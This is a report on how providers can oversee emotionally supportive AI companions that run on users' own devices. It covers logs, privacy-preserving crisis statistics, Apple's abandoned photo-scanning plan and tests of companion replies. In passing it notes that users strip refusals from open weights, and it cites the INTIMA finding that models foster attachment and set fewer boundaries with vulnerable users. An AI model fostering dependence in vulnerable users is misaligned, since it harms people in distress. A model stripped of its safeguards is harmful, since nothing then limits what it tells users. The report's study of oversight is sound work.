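# Overseeing emotionally supportive AI that runs on the user's own device

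## Companion models that run on the user's own device

An AI companion is a program that people talk to for company, affection or emotional support. Most now use a large language model, which writes replies a fragment at a time using patterns from its training. The best-known companions, such as Replika and Character.ai, work over the internet, so the user's messages go to the company's servers, which send back the replies. But some models have become small enough to run on a phone or inside a toy. A companion built on one of these is a *local companion*. Its computation happens on hardware the user holds, and nobody else receives the conversation unless the device sends it. This gives users a good deal of privacy. But the *provider*, the company that makes or supplies the companion, can no longer see what its product tells people, and it becomes unclear how anyone would notice harm, report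 it or correct the fault that caused it.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended. By this definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some of its users and a search tool for others. Laws on companion chatbots have their own definitions, but the broad one suits local systems because a general-purpose model on a phone can become someone's confidant even if no company sold it as a companion.

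Companion models that run on the user's own device engage users emotionally through fairly standard features. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026), a design for AI that runs inside the home, lists a persona, long-term memory, the ability to start a conversation unprompted, and emotional safety. The paper does not claim that companions improve mental health or relieve loneliness, because those effects would need separate long-term studies.

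### Fitting a companion onto a device

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. When a developer publishes that file for download, the model has *open weights*, and anyone can run or alter it. The main obstacle to running one on a phone is memory. At the common 16 bits per number, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes, which is all the working memory some phones have. Compression shrinks the model by storing each number less precisely. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model needs about 1.5 to 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per number, which most recent phones can spare. The paper also cites tests in which compressed models with under 4 billion parameters produced 5 to 15 tokens (word fragments) a second on modern smartphones, fast enough for a chat.

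Apple (2025) compressed most of the model it builds into its devices to 2 bits per weight and reported small changes in quality. The compressed model did about 4.6% worse on a test of multilingual arithmetic and 1.5% better on a test of general knowledge. Neither test has much to do with how a model answers someone who is upset.

*HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running language models locally, puts the limit for laptops and phones at a few billion parameters and notes that models of this size fail mainly on questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. A cloud system can pass such a question to a bigger model, but a purely local one can only work on it longer or hand it back to the user. The limit is rising, though. The larger of Apple's two newest on-device models has 20 billion parameters, which are kept in flash storage and loaded 1 to 4 billion at a time.

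A general model becomes a particular companion mostly through text. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play, each character has a card, a single block of text with labelled sections on how the character talks, what it values, how it reacts in given situations and what it does not know. The software pastes the whole card into every prompt, so anyone who can edit the card can change the companion immediately, without retraining the model.

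Memory works in much the same way, since the model's weights do not change between conversations. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes a memory system built for a children's toy that works offline. It uses an open model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits, on a small computer board with 8 gigabytes of memory. While the child is talking, the software searches its saved notes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Once the child stops, the model processes the whole session again and writes new notes, along with a profile that includes the child's name, age, gender, a personality summary and a Myers-Briggs type. To begin answering within about 5 seconds, the toy can process only about 2,500 tokens, and for 2 seconds the limit is nearer 1,000. The character description, memories, recent messages and any safety instructions must all fit within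 that limit, which is a few pages of text at most.

The software also deletes old notes by design. Each note has a retention score, R = e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the system last used the note, and S, its strength, starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every use. The software deletes a note when its score falls below a set threshold. If the threshold were 5%, a note that was never used again would last three days, and one that had been used four times would last about fifteen days from its latest use. A parent who checked the toy's memory a week after a bad conversation might find no note of it. Gupta and Hsu tested their system with larger language models playing the user and grading the results, so their scores are weak evidence of how real children would fare with it.

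### Four arrangements

Local companions come in four arrangements. The practical difference between them is who could repair one.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the model | Who can change it | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform model | The maker of the operating system | The same company, through system updates; app developers control only their own instructions and add-ons | Nothing from the model service itself, but the app that calls it may send or keep the conversation |
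| Bundled model | The app's developer, often using open weights | The developer, through an app update | Whatever the app's code sends, which may be nothing |
| Companion hardware | The manufacturer of the toy, robot or bedside device | The manufacturer, if the product can receive updates | Nothing, if the product has no connection |
| Self-assembled companion | The user, from a published model | The user | Nothing, unless the user's software or settings send it |

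*Platform models* have the widest reach. Google's platform model, Gemini Nano, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Apps call it through a system service named AICore. According to Google's developer page *Gemini Nano*, AICore isolates each request, stores no record of inputs or outputs, and has no direct internet access, so even model downloads pass through a separate open-source component. Google promises users that sensitive information never goes to the cloud or to Google, 9to5Google (2026) reported. That promise covers only the system service. AICore does not prevent the calling app from storing the conversation, as AI Engineer (2026) pointed out in notes on a conference talk about the service.

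Google and Apple can still change these models without seeing what people type. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that AICore updates in the background. Apple adjusted the guardrails on its on-device model in one system update to reduce false alarms and promised further changes in the next, according to Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026). An app developer who has trained an add-on for Apple's model must also retrain it for every new version of the base model. A companion app built on a platform model can therefore change because of a decision by a company that may not know the app exists.

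With a *bundled model*, the app's developer is responsible, even though they may not have trained any of the underlying models. Bandara and colleagues put three open models, from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, into one mobile app. They designed the app so that no patient data leaves the phone for inference (computing a reply), logging or model updates. The app supports psychiatric diagnosis, but a companion app could use the same design.

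Gupta and Hsu give a commercial reason as well as a privacy one for *companion hardware* to run offline. The manufacturer pays once for the chip instead of paying monthly for servers, and can sell the toy for a single price. However, the manufacturer then has no continuing income from the toy to pay for repairs to its model.

A *self-assembled companion* has no provider in the ordinary sense. The user downloads a model and a program to run it, such as Ollama or LM Studio, and writes or borrows a character card. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its review of earlier research notes that published weights have no "undo button" and that users can alter them until the model no longer refuses any request. The original developer can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the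 copies people already have.

A companion whose model runs on the device can still send data elsewhere. Some local companions are fully offline, like the toy. Others do all their computing locally but can send *telemetry*, which is data about use or faults. An app could keep every word on the phone and still report each night how many times its crisis check had gone off. Hybrids handle easy requests on the device and send hard ones to a server. In 2026 Apple demonstrated a hybrid crafts app in which the on-device model analysed the user's photos, then the same session switched to Apple's servers to brainstorm projects, with the full context carried over. Developers can also connect Claude or Gemini through the same framework. A companion app built this way might well send the most difficult conversations to a server, and the user might not notice.

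Safety teams may be unable to review a message even when it leaves the device. Apple says its own servers never store prompts, so a distressed user's message could go to an Apple data centre and back without leaving a record.

### What a provider can do when it sees conversations

A cloud provider that keeps conversations can do several things that the maker of an offline app cannot:

- detect a crisis as it happens, and bring in a person or a different model;
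- count incidents, and so learn whether a fault is rare or common;
- suspend an account, for instance when a user turns out to be a child;
- investigate a complaint by reading what the model actually wrote;
- change the model for everyone at once, and check whether the change helped.

To change a model for everyone, a company needs control of the server more than access to conversations, which is why Apple and Google keep some of that power over platform models. The company learns what to change from the conversations. People outside safety work often see the power to change everyone's model as a defect. *Can AI interview?* (2026), a study of AI-led research interviews, argues for local models partly because companies can withdraw cloud models at any time and update them without notice, which makes research hard to reproduce.

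Suppose a user writes late one night that she cannot see a reason to keep going. On a cloud service, her message reaches the server attached to an account. A classifier can score it before the model replies, and a high score can bring up a crisis line's number or place the conversation in a queue for a human reviewer. The score goes into a log, where an analyst can later count it with others of its kind. If the reply was dangerous and her sister complains, staff can look up the exchange. If they find the same failure elsewhere, engineers can rewrite the model's instructions that afternoon, and every user has the new version from the next message on. Providers vary in how much of this they do. (How often such messages turn up in cloud chats is a matter for the providers' own statistics.)

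The same words could instead be entered into an offline app such as NilaMind, an Android companion. Its maker writes in *Building a mental-health companion that never phones home* that the model, the crisis checks and the voice transcription all run on the phone, with no account, no server behind the app and no analytics by default. The maker's page is evidence only that the product exists, but it lists enough of the app's parts to trace what would happen to the message.

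A companion app can still check for signs of crisis when the model runs on the user's device. If the check goes off, the app can display a helpline number, but no reviewer will see the conversation. If the check misses a crisis, the maker does not find out and cannot count the miss, because the only evidence is the conversation. There is also no account for the maker to suspend. The user's sister can still write to the maker, who has no record to look up and must ask her for screenshots or an exported file. NilaMind offers a PDF export for clinicians, but someone holding the phone has to start it. If the maker learns of the fault and fixes it, the fix reaches only the phones that install the app update, and the maker again has to rely on people writing in to learn whether it worked.

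In a self-assembled companion the crisis check itself may be missing, since the user would have had to add one.

### How many people use companions, and why some choose local ones

Surveys give very different estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support, largely because the researchers asked different questions. In May 2026, Rainie and Husser screened 4,031 American adult internet users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) and classed 27% as companion users, people who use language models for emotional or social purposes. A third of that group consider their AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support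 or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults in Britain had tried an AI companion by December 2025. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, and by the paper's figures about 9% of the sample used one at least weekly. Emotional use of ordinary chatbots was more common, with 31% of weekly chatbot users turning to them for personal or emotional support. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than the average Briton.

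The estimates for American teenagers are further apart still. *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that 72% had used AI companions and 52% did so at least a few times a month. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's figure of 12% for teenagers who get emotional support or advice from chatbots. Common Sense Media asked about using companions, while Pew asked about getting emotional support or advice, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

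None of these surveys appears to count local companions separately. Rainie and Husser asked which chatbots people use and on what type of device, but a phone user gives the same answer about the device whether the model runs on the phone or in a data centre. Enock and Margetts's examples of companion platforms, Replika and Character AI, are both cloud services. The 140 million Android devices indicate how many people could run a platform model, and Lee and colleagues counted 61,408 people commenting on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025, but neither figure measures how many wanted company. Governments may not collect this data either. Chesterman reports that a Singaporean health minister told Parliament in February 2026 that chatbots had become so widespread that tracking their use in counselling was impractical. The minister was talking about chatbots in general, not just local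 ones.

There is better evidence on why people choose local models. Lee and colleagues analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the forum, and privacy was a recurring concern. One member did not want to send personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another was using language models in therapy and needed to protect patients. Members also wanted stability, because unannounced changes to cloud models had broken their setups. They wanted to avoid filters they found paternalistic, including for erotic role play. Forum members are mostly hobbyists and developers, and people who keep a companion may weigh these concerns differently.

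Bandara and colleagues cite studies in which military personnel were much less likely to seek mental health treatment when they believed that commanding officers might see their data. Prisoners may have similar fears about parole hearings. People with this much at stake may not use a companion that reports anything to anybody, so even modest telemetry could drive away some of its intended users.

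Companion models that run on the user's own device are less private than many users probably assume. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested popular software for running models at home and found that prompts could remain in the computer's memory after the model had answered, and that some programs also save conversations to disk as plain text. This leftover text is a risk for anyone who shares a computer, but after a harmful conversation it may also be the only record of what the model wrote. On 4 July 2026, the researchers also counted 32,723 Ollama installations that were reachable from the public internet.

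## Provider logs, and statistics gathered without collecting conversations

Cloud providers can count worrying conversations because the conversations pass through their servers. The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the figures together would overstate the total.

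These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates of distress. If the 0.15% rate still held, it would amount to about 1.35 million people a week. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the earlier total, just over a million, was several times the volume of the main American crisis line.

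OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, had clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag conversations that fit. The company warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could just mean that OpenAI had narrowed a definition.

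Logs also let a provider check whether a fix worked. After an update to its GPT-5 model, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. But OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and measured the results. Clinicians from its network compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on deliberately hard conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so experts would disagree about a fair number of the replies behind any such figure.

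Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a similar analysis, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, in June 2025. Its software summarised and grouped about 4.5 million conversations so that staff saw patterns rather than individual chats. About 2.9% were emotional conversations such as counselling, coaching or companionship, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. The 2.9% is compatible with OpenAI's 0.15% because OpenAI counted users rather than conversations, and its figure covers crises, while Anthropic's also includes conversations such as asking for advice about a break-up.

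### From counting messages to studying people

A weekly rate does not show how distress is spread among users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied this for ChatGPT's voice mode in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt that asked a language model a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The software made about 36 million of these judgements on over 3 million conversations, which no person read. It kept only the labels, attached to an internal user number, which let the researchers follow about 6,000 heavy users for three months.

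Even among heavy users, the majority triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Some users' conversations became more emotional over the three months, but OpenAI did not know enough about its users for the researchers to say whether the chatbot or something else in their lives had caused the change.

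To study causes, the same two organisations ran a randomised trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person got one of three versions (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or free choice), making nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

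Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers assigned the version and the task, but participants chose how long to talk, so this last result is a correlation and could arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

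The trial also casts doubt on a finding from the logs. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, text produced more emotional conversation overall. This is probably because people who choose voice differ from people who choose text, and a provider with only logs would have wrongly concluded that voice makes conversations more emotional.

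MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. It also reports that an idea from the study, prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, made no progress for months.

The trial is easier to repeat with local companions than the log analysis is. Its four main outcomes came from questionnaires, which work as well when the model runs on a phone. Researchers could give volunteers different versions of an offline app and survey them each week. The phone would need to record how long each person talked, and researchers would need permission to collect only that number. The trial's results may not apply to users of local companions, since 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot and few showed much dependence on ChatGPT at the start.

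### What logs miss

Logs do not record what happens after the user closes the app. OpenAI's 0.15% figure does not show how many of those people later called a helpline, told a friend or attempted suicide. Anthropic found that users' language tended to become slightly more positive during a conversation, but said it could not tell whether the improvement lasted.

The same gap affects OpenAI's figures on teenagers. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that this is their average daily use and that fewer than 2% use it for over three hours at a stretch. OpenAI also reported that users paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

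Logs also don't help with problems that nobody is looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when ChatGPT users first began having delusional conversations on a large scale, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore missed how common these conversations had become. Staffing is another limit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

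Parental alerts are a recent test of how well a cloud provider acts on the conversations it can see. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take some hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, covers both sides.

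Provider logs can reveal faults that users would not report. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations for misbehaviour by its models, and some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to users. The maker of an offline companion depends mostly on user reports, so it is likely to miss faults of this kind.

### Randomised response

A maker can estimate how often conversations go wrong without reading them. Suppose a companion app runs a crisis check on each user's phone all week, and at the end of the week the phone records a 1 if the check ever went off and a 0 if it did not. The maker wants to know what share of phones recorded a 1 without learning which phones they are.

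The statistician Stanley Warner solved this problem in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. In the phone version, the software sends the true digit with probability p, which is more than half, and the opposite digit with probability 1 − p. Any 1 that a phone sends may well be false, so its owner can always deny that anything happened.

The maker can still recover the overall rate, because it knows how often phones lie. Let π be the true share of phones holding a 1. The chance that a randomly chosen phone sends a 1 is

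λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1).

If y is the share of 1s among the n reports that arrive, the maker puts y in place of λ and solves for π:

estimate of π = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

This is right on average, since y is equal to λ on average. Its variance is that of y, which is λ(1 − λ)/n, divided by (2p − 1)². Writing λ out in full splits the result into two parts:

variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²).

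The first part is the ordinary sampling error of a direct count. The second is the error added by the lying. It does not depend on π, so it stays just as large when the event is very rare, which makes randomised response a poor tool for counting crises.

*Differential privacy* gives a way to choose p. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a limit on how much any one person's data can affect what an observer sees. A method satisfies it at level ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. In randomised response, a phone holding a 1 sends a 1 with probability p, and a phone holding a 0 sends a 1 with probability 1 − p. The factor is therefore p/(1 − p), and setting it equal to e^ε gives p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, p is about 0.731, so phones send the opposite of the value they hold about 27%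 of the time.

If the true rate is OpenAI's 0.15% and the maker wants a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.09% to 0.21%. With direct counting, n must be 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.0003², or about 16,600 users, of whom around 25 would hold a 1.

With randomised response at ε = 1, the second part of the variance adds 0.9207 to the 0.0015 in the numerator of that fraction, and n rises to about 10.2 million. About 2.76 million phones would send a 1, and nearly all of those reports would be false. The maker would be looking for about 7,100 more 1s than it would expect if nobody had been in crisis.

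Raising ε quickly reduces the number of users needed but removes most of the privacy protection. The table shows how many users each method needs for the same standard error, and the probability that a phone sending a 1 really holds a 1.

| Method | Users needed | Chance that a reported 1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 16,600 | 100% |
| Randomised response, ε = 8 | 20,400 | 82% |
| Randomised response, ε = 4 | 228,000 | 7.6% |
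| Randomised response, ε = 2 | 2.0 million | 1.1% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 10.2 million | 0.4% |
| Secure aggregation, with noise at ε = 1 added to the total | 17,900 | The server sees no individual reports |

Google could find 10 million phones, since its platform model is on over 140 million Android devices, but the maker of a small companion app almost certainly could not.

### Secure aggregation

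Randomised response makes the total very noisy because every phone adds its own noise. With *secure aggregation*, the server can recover only the sum of the phones' digits, so only the sum needs noise.

For example, suppose three phones, A, B and C, hold the values 0, 1 and 0, and use arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 99. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 47 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 85 for B and C. The first phone in each pair adds the number to its value and the second subtracts it. A sends 0 + 47 + 12 = 59. B sends 1 − 47 + 85 = 39. C sends 0 − 12 − 85 = −97, which wraps around to 3. Each of these results looks random to the server, but they add up to 101, which wraps around to 1. This is the total of the phones' original values, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once.

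If a phone loses its connection partway through, its secret numbers no longer cancel and the total is meaningless. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a practical fix in 2017. Each phone gives the others fragments of its secrets in advance, so that if it drops out, enough of the remaining phones can combine their fragments to work out what it would have cancelled. In another design, Prio, each phone splits its number into two random-looking parts and sends them to servers run by separate organisations. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the two totals are combined to get the answer. This protects users only as long as the two organisations do not pool their data.

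An exact total can still expose someone. If the count was 25 last week and is 26 after one new user joined, that user probably had a crisis. The usual remedy is to add random noise with a variance of 2/ε² to the total. At ε = 1, the noise is typically one or two people, however many phones take part. With this noise, the maker in the example would need about 17,900 users, only 1,300 more than for a direct count.

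Each weekly report weakens the privacy guarantee, though. Under the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so a phone that reports every week at ε = 1 reaches ε = 52 after a year. A maker could limit this by collecting reports less often, or from a different random group of phones each time.

A crisis count measures how troubled the users are, but the maker mostly needs to know how often its model responds badly to a crisis. If the model mishandles one crisis in ten, the rate to measure is 0.015%. Measuring that with the same relative precision requires about 179,000 users with secure aggregation, and about a billion with randomised response at ε = 1.

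None of this works for a toy with no connection. It barely applies to companions that users assemble themselves, because those users would have to install the counting software and have little reason to.

### Errors that more users cannot fix

The phone counts alarms from its crisis check, which makes mistakes. If the check catches a share s of the users who are in crisis and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the maker sees a rate of f + π(s − f), where π is the true share of users in crisis. If s is 90% and f is 0.1%, a true rate of 0.15% shows up as 0.23%, and about two in five of the flagged users were never in crisis. If f is 1% instead, the same true rate shows up as 1.13%. Counting more users would make that figure more precise but would not correct the error.

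The formula has the same form as the one for randomised response, because the check's errors act like a second biased coin. The maker can undo the first coin since it chose the bias. To undo the second it has to know s and f for its own users, and it can estimate those only from conversations that somebody has read and labelled. OpenAI has such conversations and still tolerates false alarms in order to catch enough of the real cases. (Controlled tests can estimate a detector's accuracy on written examples.)

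A count of zero is also easy to misread, because among n users it still allows a true rate of up to roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − π)^n, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. A maker whose 2,000 users report no crises can rule out only rates above 0.15%, so its users could be in crisis as often as ChatGPT's. If the check misses half of all crises, the limit doubles to 0.3%.

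People can also send false reports. In the direct count of 16,600 users, 25 fake phones that always sent a 1 would double the apparent rate. Under randomised response at ε = 1, the estimator counts each reported 1 as more than one person to correct for the random false answers, so about 9,700 fakes among 10.2 million phones would double the rate. Basic secure aggregation is more vulnerable because a single phone could send 5,000 instead of 1 undetected. Prio and similar systems require each phone to attach a cryptographic proof that its number is in the allowed range, but a fake phone can still send a false 1.

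Makers also have a motive to tamper with the statistics. A company that sets the threshold at which its detector flags a crisis can lower its published crisis rate by raising that threshold, and outsiders would have no conversations to check the rate against. An independent reviewer would need to see the detector and its settings as well as the published rate.

### Volunteer panels

A maker could instead ask a panel of volunteers to upload whole conversations, or to answer a monthly questionnaire and let the app send detailed reports. The maker can learn from the panel what happened to people after their conversations, which neither logs nor private statistics can show. It can also use the uploaded conversations to measure the detector's errors.

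A panel's estimates can be wrong if the people who volunteer differ from those who don't. If people in crisis are half as likely to volunteer as other users, a true rate of 0.15% will look like about 0.075%, whether the panel has ten thousand members or a million. The OpenAI and MIT research had this problem even though it could reach ChatGPT's whole user base. Phang and colleagues got 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey of people who used voice mode, but the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on mobile devices. In the trial, about 61% of the people recruited did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

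Selection bias is probably worse for local companions, because many people choose them so that nobody can see what they write. Those who agree to share are likely to have the least to hide. Knowing that a researcher may read their conversations could also change what they write.

Better privacy technology may not persuade the rest. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to use one. Being able to delete conversations helped most. Processing on the device helped less, partly because people had trouble understanding it, and many doubted that any control would work as promised. Randomised response is unlikely to reassure people who find on-device processing hard to understand. A maker might do better to show users the exact report before sending it and let them cancel it.

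A maker can measure how panel members compare with everyone else. It could use secure aggregation to gather one simple figure from all phones, such as minutes of use, and check whether the panel's average matches. A match would not prove that the panel represents people in crisis, but a large mismatch would be a clear warning.

### How Apple and Google use private statistics

Both companies have collected statistics in these ways for about a decade, mainly for routine purposes. Google's RAPPOR, which Úlfar Erlingsson and colleagues described in 2014, used randomised response in Chrome to estimate, for example, which home pages were common, since unwanted software often changes that setting. To stop Google from averaging away the noise over many reports, the browser stored its randomised answer and reused it. Reusing an answer works better for a home page, which seldom changes, than for a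 weekly crisis check.

Apple began in 2016 with questions such as which emoji people use most. Its published overview gives ε = 4 for emoji, with one report a day. For the Health app it gives ε = 2, and the report covers which types of health data people edit, never the values. Jun Tang and colleagues, who examined an early version of the system on Macs, found in 2017 that the total privacy loss could reach ε = 16 per day. At that level the mathematical guarantee is very weak, so users have to rely on Apple's other protections, such as removing identifiers from the reports.

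In 2025 Apple extended the approach to its AI features. For Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from a description, Apple checks whether a particular phrase has appeared on the phones of people who share analytics, and the phones send noisy replies. Apple says the method reveals popular prompts and cannot discover rare ones. That is an advantage for emoji, but such a system would also hide dangerous replies from a companion, because they are rare.

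The closest precedent for a distress count comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Apple and Google built a system that warned people who had been near someone infected. To help health authorities learn whether it was working, phones whose owners agreed split each statistic into two encrypted parts. One went to the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, and the other to the US National Cancer Institute. The authorities saw only combined totals, such as how many phones had shown a warning. A regulator could ask for crisis counts in the same form, though crises are much harder to count because whether one occurred is less clear-cut than whether a phone showed a warning.

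### Apple's plan to scan photos on the device

A provider can learn about a population from private statistics, but to help or report a particular person, it needs the device to send something about that person. Apple faced strong public objections to this in 2021.

In August 2021 Apple announced that before uploading photos to iCloud, its online storage service, iPhones would check them for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would turn each photo into a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. It would compare the code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images and attach an encrypted result to the upload. The phone could not determine whether a photo had matched, and Apple could not open the results until an account had about 30 matches. Then an Apple employee would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and,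 if they did show abuse, report the account to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The main objection was that Apple could later expand the system, which it had limited to one kind of image and to photos being uploaded to iCloud. Digital rights groups argued that a government could demand that Apple add codes for political images or scan everything on the phone. More than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to drop the plan. Within two weeks of the announcement, developers had extracted a version of the matching software from an existing iPhone system and produced two different images with the same code. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers argued that scanning on the device can fail to catch offenders, who can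 study the software and evade it, while exposing everyone else to surveillance.

Apple replied that it would refuse any government demand to widen the list. It said it would include only codes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently, so no single government could add one by itself. It also said a second check on its servers would catch artificial matches, and that its design was more private than other companies' practice of scanning every photo on a server. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that engineers could make scanning on the device safe in many situations, and that critics should weigh the risks against the harm to children.

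Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the plan revived, Apple made much the same argument as its critics had, writing that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. In December 2024, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued Apple for dropping the plan, alleging that the decision had left known images in circulation.

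A companion that reported its user's crises to the provider would face the same objections and be harder to defend. Apple's system looked for copies of images that experts had already identified. A crisis check has to interpret what someone means, so it would make far more mistakes, and the people it flagged would mostly be ill or unhappy rather than suspected of a crime. Aggregate counts don't name anyone, but a maker could still update the software later to count other things.

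Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, Communication Safety, which checks pictures that children send or receive in Messages for nudity, blurs any it finds, and offers advice. Apple originally planned to alert the parents of children under 13 as well. Critics warned that the alerts could endanger some children at home, for instance by revealing that a child was gay, and Apple removed them before release. The check runs on the phone, and Apple receives no report when it finds nudity.

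## Controlled tests of companion models and on-device safeguards

A maker that cannot see users' conversations can still test its companion before release. Testers or other software talk to the companion and grade its replies, so users don't have to send anything. In one respect, this works better for local companions than for cloud ones, because a local model is a file, and a test result applies to every phone that runs that file with the same settings. A cloud company can change its model the day after a test. If a local model has open weights, outsiders can run the tests too.

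Most published tests have used models running on servers. Their results apply only partly to a local companion, because its character card, memory and compression could all change its replies.

### Replies to users who grow attached

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how models reply to people who treat them as companions. The researchers used 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI to draw up a list of 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people or using it in place of therapy. They then had three open models write messages showing each behaviour, and kept 368 after discarding four poor ones.

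Four models answered every message once: the open-weight Gemma-3 (Google) and Phi-4 (Microsoft), and the commercial o3-mini (OpenAI) and Claude-4 Sonnet (Anthropic). A fifth model graded the answers for eight traits. Four traits encourage companionship, such as sounding human or prolonging the conversation. The other four set boundaries, such as pointing the user towards other people.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. This tendency was strongest in Gemma-3 and weakest in Phi-4, with the commercial models in between. Both open models belong to families with versions small enough to run on a phone, so a developer's choice between them may be an important safety decision.

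The models also tended to set fewer boundaries when users sounded more vulnerable. All four explained their technical limits when a user claimed that the AI was growing or learning. Claude was the most likely of the four to refuse a human role in romantic conversations, but it set as few boundaries as Gemma-3 when users disclosed problems such as depression.

INTIMA counts a follow-up question as prolonging the conversation, though a good listener would often ask one, so its results do not measure harm. The models were also run on hosted servers with no character card. A developer could instead run the 368 messages on a phone with the card loaded, which would take about two hours at ten tokens a second and 200 tokens a reply.

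### Simulated conversations with people at risk

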